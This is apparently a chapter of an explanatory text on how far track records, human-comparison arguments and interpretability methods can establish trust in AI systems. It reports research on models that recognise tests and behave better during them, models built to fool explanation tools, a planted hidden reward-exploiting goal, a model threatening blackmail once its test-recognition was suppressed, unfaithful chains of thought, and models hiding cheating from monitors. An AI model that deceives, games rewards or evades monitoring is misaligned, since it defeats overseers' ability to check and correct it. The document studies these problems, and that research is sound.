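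A defender of track records can answer most of these objections by proposing better testing. Developers can run more trials, vary the conditions, release a system gradually, and repeat the tests after every update. This works well for a loan network, which can accumulate thousands of cases in a week. Testing is less useful when the conditions of use cannot be reproduced beforehand, or when failures must be extremely rare, since bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In those cases, the defender has to rely on the other sources of reliability, such as verification.

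### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can do well on a test by using a pattern that holds in the test data but fails elsewhere, as in the story of the network that told tanks apart by the weather. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, which dates from the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, the weighted-sum method described earlier, scored 0.77.

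A third model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. The researchers could delete the rule from the readable model, but they could not tell whether the neural network had learned the same thing, or what else it had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients.

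Checking the network against old records would not have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma really had died less often in those records. Defenders of track records reply that the prediction was correct and the mistake was in the proposed use. The data showed who dies when given normal treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. They would therefore test a system on the exact decision it will inform. The reply is sound, but it depends on someone noticing that these are different questions. In this case, people noticed because they could read the rules of another model.

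Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe a different shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that staff place in the corner of the picture.

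Knowing which hospital an image came from therefore helped a great deal in predicting disease. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the same scale. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

This example counts less against the defender's view, because the researchers found the weakness by testing the network somewhere else. Testing in several places is a good general way to catch shortcuts that vary from place to place. But it will miss a shortcut that all the test sites share, and nobody can test every combination of circumstances. Having some idea of what the model responds to helps testers decide which conditions to vary.

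Newer AI systems can still answer correctly without using the evidence they are supposed to rely on. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft gave leading AI models medical questions that require an image, but removed the images. Several models still chose the right answer more often than they would have by guessing. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

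### Systems that can recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars had a clean record in the laboratory but broke the limits on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, an ability called evaluation awareness.

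The clearest evidence that this can affect results comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking an instruction. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

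The researchers concluded that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement might come from the models' awareness of being tested. The trained models remarked more often in their chain of thought that someone might be testing them. When the researchers varied how much of this reasoning was present, covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not.

Other developers have reported the same problem. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The problem was more serious with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its February 2026 system card. When Apollo tested early versions, the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

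A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests. Researchers have begun to look for signs of recognition in models' internal activity too. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation.

Evaluation awareness undermines the 3/*n* calculation. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves at other times, so the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. Nobody knows the true share, so nobody can calculate the correct bound. The clean record is therefore poor evidence that the model behaves well outside tests, although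 it does not follow that the model behaves badly there.

The hardest objection for a defender of track records is that a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind don't address this. The best reply is to collect the record from real use instead. Jacovi and Miller regard cases that arise after release as the most realistic evidence of a system's general behaviour, though testers cannot control which cases come up. Developers can also build tests from real past conversations, which are harder for the system to distinguish from ordinary use. This reply works well for frequent, minor faults, such as a chatbot giving wrong opening hours, but poorly for rare, serious harm, because real people suffer the first failures and the situation that matters most may not occur until the system can already do damage.

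## Are human decision-makers any easier to understand?

Banks, courts and armies have always relied on people, whose internal processing nobody understands. Nobody can read a loan officer's brain, but her bank still lets her make decisions and disciplines her if she makes bad ones. Some writers conclude that it is inconsistent to demand more of a machine.

### The double-standard argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They accept that deep networks are opaque and support a right to an explanation, but they dispute what the explanation has to contain. A loan officer might explain a refusal by citing a missed payment. She does not describe what happened in her brain, and she may not know that the applicant's unshaven face put her off. They argue that if people accept such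 a reason from her, they should accept the same kind of reason from a machine.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separated three ways of explaining behaviour: by what a thing is made of, by how its parts work together, and by what it believes and wants. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation of the third kind, even though it doesn't describe what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think the equivalent for an algorithm is a statement of which factors counted most, or of what would have changed the result, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan.

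Zerilli and colleagues worry that stricter rules for AI than for people would keep out good systems. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be deployed unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Such a rule could keep an accurate system out of the courts and leave the work to judges whose own reasoning is only partly open to review. Appeal courts, for instance, seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes of a decision, not on who or what makes it. They accept, though, that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

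In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, applies the argument to war. She describes a 2011 incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers called in an air attack on what they took to be armed men building a fighting position. The people they had seen were girls cutting grass with sickles. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this probably affected what they saw. She argues that a well-designed algorithm would have judged the danger from longer-term data, and that an AI system able to explain itself could be easier to correct than a person. But she compares real soldiers with a hypothetical machine, and her conclusion depends on the success of research that the American military was still funding.

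### Do people know why they decide?

Kovite relies on two well-known lines of psychological research. The older one comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

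In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide, an American brand. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

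Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing their own mental processes. In one of their experiments, readers found a sad passage from a novel equally moving with or without its description of a messy crib. Yet most people who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. People who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect, so the first group probably knew no more about their own reactions than the second. On this account, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

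The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision process but not part of it, so failing to recognize its effect does not show that people cannot observe their own decision-making. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it is little help to a refused applicant, who wants to know about anything that influenced the decision.

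The stocking study also cannot show which shoppers were influenced, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported afterwards. In the other cases, many defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real choices. The researchers called the effect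 choice blindness.

Other researchers have repeated the effect, but detection rates vary widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 manipulations. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, they detected 18.9% of 238 manipulations at once, but 60.9% at some point. The gap between the last two figures could mean that some people notice a swap and say nothing.

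Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Across two experiments with 64 participants, pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant reported them. The researchers conclude that many people notice the swap but hesitate to speak up. Participants had five seconds to look at each picture on a screen before explaining their choice, so the result may not fully apply to the original card trick. If it does, people know their own choices better than Johansson and colleagues thought, but they also give reasons for choices they know they did not make, which is still a problem for anyone relying on those reasons.

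*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges Nisbett and Wilson more directly. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that participants had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

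These results are compatible with the older ones. A loan officer with nine figures on a form is much like the people choosing homes, and can probably tell her manager which figure mattered most. But like the stocking shoppers, she may be unaware of influences that are not on the form, such as the applicant's appearance. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that the reasons people give can be incomplete or false, though the evidence does not show that they usually are.

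### Is a stricter standard for machines justified?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that human-style reasons are sometimes not enough. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this would not tell an engineer what to fix. They add that people have far more control over the design of machines than over the design of one another, and so are more responsible for how machines are designed.

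This is a good argument for demanding information about how machines are built, but a weaker one for demanding that someone interpret a network's weights, because an engineer can learn from a diagram that a system depends on one sensor.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks' outputs have no human-style reasons behind them. An image classifier may combine the colours of hundreds of pixels in a way that matches no concept people have. Even if it would have labelled a picture "dog" had one pixel been blue, knowing this does not help anyone predict its label for the next picture. The argument is weaker for a loan network, whose inputs include familiar things like income and debt. It also does not show that anyone could meet a demand for internal knowledge, since nobody can explain what the combination of pixels means. It is still a reason to keep networks like the image classifier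 away from decisions for which people owe someone an explanation.

In a different reply, *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be as opaque as machines, but argues that people's hidden processes are more alike, more stable and safer than a machine's. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, while developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different purposes. A commander can foresee that soldiers will be jumpy after a week of attacks, and can order them to look twice before firing. No commander would expect a soldier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, as the network in Zednik's story did.

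But people are not as good at predicting one another as this suggests. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, those people predicted that having others present would make no difference. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

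Hill's argument still supports looking inside machines, because people cannot fill the gaps in a machine's explanation from their own experience. But the aim of looking inside is to predict what the machine will do, and Hill accepts that this difference between humans and machines might disappear if people had long observed a single kind of AI that changed slowly. Knowing how a system works internally matters most when observing its behavior is unreliable, for example when a model can tell that it is being tested.

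Another difference is that a manager can question a loan officer without knowing anything about her brain. If she says she refused an applicant because of a missed payment, the manager can check whether there was one and whether she approved other people who had missed payments. If the reason is false or she applied it inconsistently, the manager can reverse the decision or discipline her. This works even if she thought of the reason after deciding, because the manager wants to know whether the decision was justified.

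Questioning people only helps if someone examines their answers. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". Kovite describes the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This assumed that the crew was looking at the right compound, which was in doubt. The question did not stop the attack, but it produced an answer that others could judge and that someone could be asked to defend.

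Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because they can be tempted to behave badly, while machines cannot be tempted. That is a fair point about bribery, but sanctions also ensure that somebody answers for the harm. Since a machine cannot bear blame, a person or institution has to. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, likewise argues that a public agency should remain fully responsible for a decision and answer questions about it in ordinary language, even if the calculation behind it is not mathematically transparent.

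A loan officer who says that missed payments count against applicants can follow that rule next time, but a clerk who says the same about a neural network does not change the network and may be wrong about it. If a language model is asked to explain itself, its explanation may also be false. The bank can test the clerk's claim by rerunning applications without the missed payments. It could not test the officer this way, because she would remember the earlier versions. In this respect, a machine's reasons are easier to check than a person's, and nobody has to understand the network's weights to check them.

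Finally, a fault in a machine can affect far more people than a fault in one person's judgment. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who each handle 1,000 applications, 100 of them from self-employed people. If one officer unfairly refuses all self-employed applicants, 100 people are refused, and some of them may succeed with another officer. If the bank uses one network with the same fault for all 100,000 applications, 10,000 people are refused, and they will get the same answer at every branch.

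Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also reach millions, such as those of supreme court judges, and that high stakes call for high standards in either case. This addresses the number of people affected but not the repetition. Disagreement among 100 officers about similar applicants can alert the bank to a problem, whereas a single network gives it no such warning. Still, the bank could find this fault by comparing refusal rates, without examining the network's internal processing, and could then correct it in every branch at once. Scale does make it more worthwhile to study a network's internal processing, because whatever the bank learns about one network applies to all of that network's decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people may accept less transparency from the loan officer because she has a right to privacy and the network does not.

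## How much can present methods explain?

A bank that wants to know why its network rejected an applicant can run software that estimates how much each input mattered, or try to trace the calculation inside the network. If the system is a language model, the bank can also read its chain of thought. It can avoid the question by starting with a model simple enough for people to follow.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. It is faithful to the extent that it describes the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when shoppers were influenced by the position of a pair of stockings but gave other reasons for choosing it. Faithfulness is hard to check directly because doing so requires knowing the true process, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.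 Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the input or the network and seeing whether the results match the explanation.

### Dividing up a loan score

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. The best-known version, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning.

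Suppose a network scores loan applicants out of 100, where higher is better. One applicant scores 20 when the network is given neither her income nor her age, 50 with income alone, 30 with age alone and 80 with both. Together the two inputs add 60 points, but each input's share depends on which is added first.

| Order | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
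| Age first | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

With more inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is the average, over all possible orders, of

*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score from those inputs alone. The shares always add up to the whole difference, here 60, which researchers call completeness. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

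Even exact Shapley values don't show whether inputs interact. In this example, income and age add 20 points more together than they would separately, and the method splits that bonus equally between them. Suppose a second network gives 60 for income alone and 40 for age alone, with the other two scores unchanged. It gives no bonus for the combination, yet its Shapley values are also 40 and 20. An applicant who receives only those two values can't tell which network produced her score.

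What a score "without income" means is also unclear, because the network needs a number for every input. The software usually fills the gap with other applicants' incomes and averages the results. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the network's outputs for them affect the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless input instead when a record looked artificial. The explanations often named the harmless input as the most important. A bank would have to build such a model deliberately, much as Volkswagen built software that detected emissions tests.

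### Explanations that ignore the network

For a network that classifies images, attribution methods usually produce a heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

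Some methods passed the test. Others, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines the objects in a picture. A map that traces a dog's outline may therefore look convincing only because the picture contains a dog. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

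Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often picked different inputs as the most important for the same output, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered that output. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements, and they had no agreed way to settle them. A bank with conflicting explanations for a decision could pick whichever one makes it look best.

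Better software would not remove every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attribution methods, a large class that includes SHAP, can fail to answer basic questions about a flexible model. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each.

Suppose a network scores applicants on a single input, income. An attribution method that satisfies completeness must then give income the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 60 and the average is 20, income gets 40 points. But a slightly higher income might raise her score in one network with these scores and lower it in another. The attribution is 40 in both, so she can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a test that uses only the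 attribution can do no better than random guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, for example by rerunning the application with a higher income.

Their proof concerns models flexible enough to bend in many places, so attribution may still be safe for simpler ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result for extremely simple functions, in which only one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. A bank might, for instance, report one figure for employment history instead of separate figures for job title, employer and years in work. That would reflect more accurately what the method can separate, but it would tell an applicant less about which fact to dispute.

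### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Feature attribution relates inputs to outputs and skips the steps between them. Anthropic's researchers have tried to recover those steps in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the results. Because of superposition, single units rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used the following procedure:

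1. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". Here a feature is an internal component that is often active for one recognisable property, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 9.
2. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. The result is an attribution graph, in which features are points and their contributions are arrows.
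3. They removed the weak contributions, then labelled the remaining features and grouped related ones by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

Researchers traced how a language model adds 36 and 59 and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

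When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for that conversation showed the same two routes as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

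The difference matters for predicting the model's mistakes. Someone who believes the written explanation would expect the model to forget to carry a 1. The two routes suggest a different kind of error. If the rough estimate came out near 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by ten.

The best evidence for the graph comes from changing the features. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

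A similar test worked when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained an intermediate step for Texas, and when the researchers swapped in the features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This result is not limited to one company's model. *ADAG* (2026), which introduces an automatic way to describe attribution graphs, notes that another team found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model.

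These tests are not fully independent of the graph, because the way the researchers hold features at chosen values guarantees that some of the effects inside the model agree with it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. To produce some of these changes, the researchers had to make features far more active than they were in the original prompt, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

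### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, but Anthropic says people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

The graphs also miss parts of the calculation. The second network does not reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers account for the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each step. A graph therefore shows the effects of that selection but not what caused it.

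The graphs can also fail to explain why a model did not do something. The researchers tricked the model into spelling out "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and it began to give instructions before refusing. The graph could not show why it had not refused sooner, because graphs leave out inactive features. The researchers had to look for those separately. An investigator will often want to know why a system failed to act, for example why it did not respond to signs that a target was a civilian.

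Two medical examples from the same study show how much the results vary. In the first, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word was not in the prompt, and the model suggested asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. A doctor could learn something useful from the graph for this case. In the second example, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared diagnoses, so a doctor could not learn much from it.

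Other researchers have had trouble reproducing one of the best-known findings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet, features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took as evidence of planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) divided this result into three claims and tested them on openly available models. It confirmed one claim but not the two needed to show planning, one of which is that features for the planned word are active beforehand. It does not call either claim refuted. The models may work differently from Haiku, or the feature sets available for them may lack the relevant features. The Anthropic team had itself found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

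The most important limit for safety is that finding no dangerous computation is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would be very likely to miss one.

### Reading words off internal activity

Anthropic has since published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues. It produces a list of the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write, either now or later. At each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in activity would affect the activity of the final layer, from which the model picks its next word. They average this over 1,000 texts:

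*J* = average of ∂(activity at the final layer) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's current activity by *J* gives an estimate of that activity's usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because *J* is averaged over many texts, it leaves out effects specific to any one text.

The highest-scoring words are often absent from both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears on the list partway through the processing. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These results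 show that the patterns help produce the answers.

The researchers also tried the lens on models with flaws that Anthropic had planted during training. One model had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the program that scores its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the model was asked for a banana bread recipe, and never appeared for a comparison model without the goal. An older version of the technique found neither word. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the planted goal. In a real audit, they would have to notice an unexpected word in a long list and work out what it meant.

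The lens can also help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that tempted it to blackmail an executive, the lens's list included "fake" and "fictional", and the model behaved well. After the researchers suppressed such patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

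The patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but went on writing fluent Spanish, so its ability to write in Spanish did not depend on those patterns. The lens can also find only concepts named by a single word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. And if it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list does not show how the three are related.

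Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, he writes that he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but also to produce many false alarms. He does not think it will reliably flag everything important, and he thinks almost no existing interpretability technique does.

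### Is complete understanding possible?

Researchers disagree about whether such methods will ever explain a whole language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Meeting that goal would require far more than insight into a quarter of short prompts, though not an explanation of every weight.

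Complete explanations exist for very small models. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network only to add whole numbers. They verified its method and how its weights carry it out, including in the rare cases that ordinary training tends to neglect. They required the network to have no known way to fail. Nobody has come close to this for a commercial model, whose addition features also help to predict astronomical measurements and the dates of journal articles.

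Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the approach can be extended that far. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare language models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which nobody can reduce to a short account of their parts. They prefer to study large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues explained that they too had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, in their case for practical reasons, and towards problems where they could measure whether a technique helped. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the small readable circuits described earlier, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

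The disagreement depends largely on whether a faithful account of a large model could be short enough for a person to read. Lindsey and colleagues found that explaining even simple answers seemed to need an enormous graph, and that their readable diagrams left most of it out. If that holds generally, a complete explanation would be as hard to read as the weights themselves. This is less of a problem for narrow questions. For example, a person can establish that a model's answer about Dallas depends on an intermediate step representing Texas without understanding the rest of the model. The evidence so far supports partial explanations of this kind, but gives little reason to expect complete ones soon.

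### Does a chain of thought show how a model reached its answer?

A chain of thought is ordinary text, so it is much easier to read than an attribution graph. It also affects the answer, since the model's earlier words become part of the input for the words that follow. But it may leave out some of the factors that influenced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps matched its internal calculation in some examples. They matched for the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, the model claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. When the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and made up an intermediate figure that would lead to it, although its written steps looked like a normal calculation.

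In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

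In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to use the hint almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who relied on the chain of thought would have been unlikely to notice what the models had learned.

These experiments used hints that a model can follow without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a model needs written steps to complete a harder task, it has to put much of the relevant reasoning into the text. They found that models had difficulty hiding this reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long, complicated plan than about a small influence on a decision,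 so it is more useful to a developer looking for sabotage than to a loan applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her.

A chain of thought is monitorable if someone reading it can detect the behaviour that developers are worried about. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because the text can omit many details and still reveal an attempt to cheat. Training can also destroy monitorability. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about doing so. When they penalised it for such remarks, it often continued to cheat but stopped writing about its intention.

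The monitorability of chains of thought can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Developers who use chains of thought as a safeguard therefore need to measure monitorability again for each model and have another safeguard ready in case it falls.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for important decisions, developers should avoid black boxes instead of trying to explain them. If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, she says, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. For example, if it disagrees with the black box about one applicant in ten, a tenth of applicants receive an explanation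 of a decision the black box did not make.

This is a strong objection to explanations that try to imitate a whole network with a simpler model. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as claims about the result of rerunning one application with a higher income, because rerunning the application does not involve imitating the network.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. An algorithm called CORELS, by Elaine Angelino and colleagues, searched data from Florida for a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

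1. Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three earlier offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information. A defendant can check the rules in a minute and object that they penalise young men or that records of earlier offences partly reflect where the police patrol.

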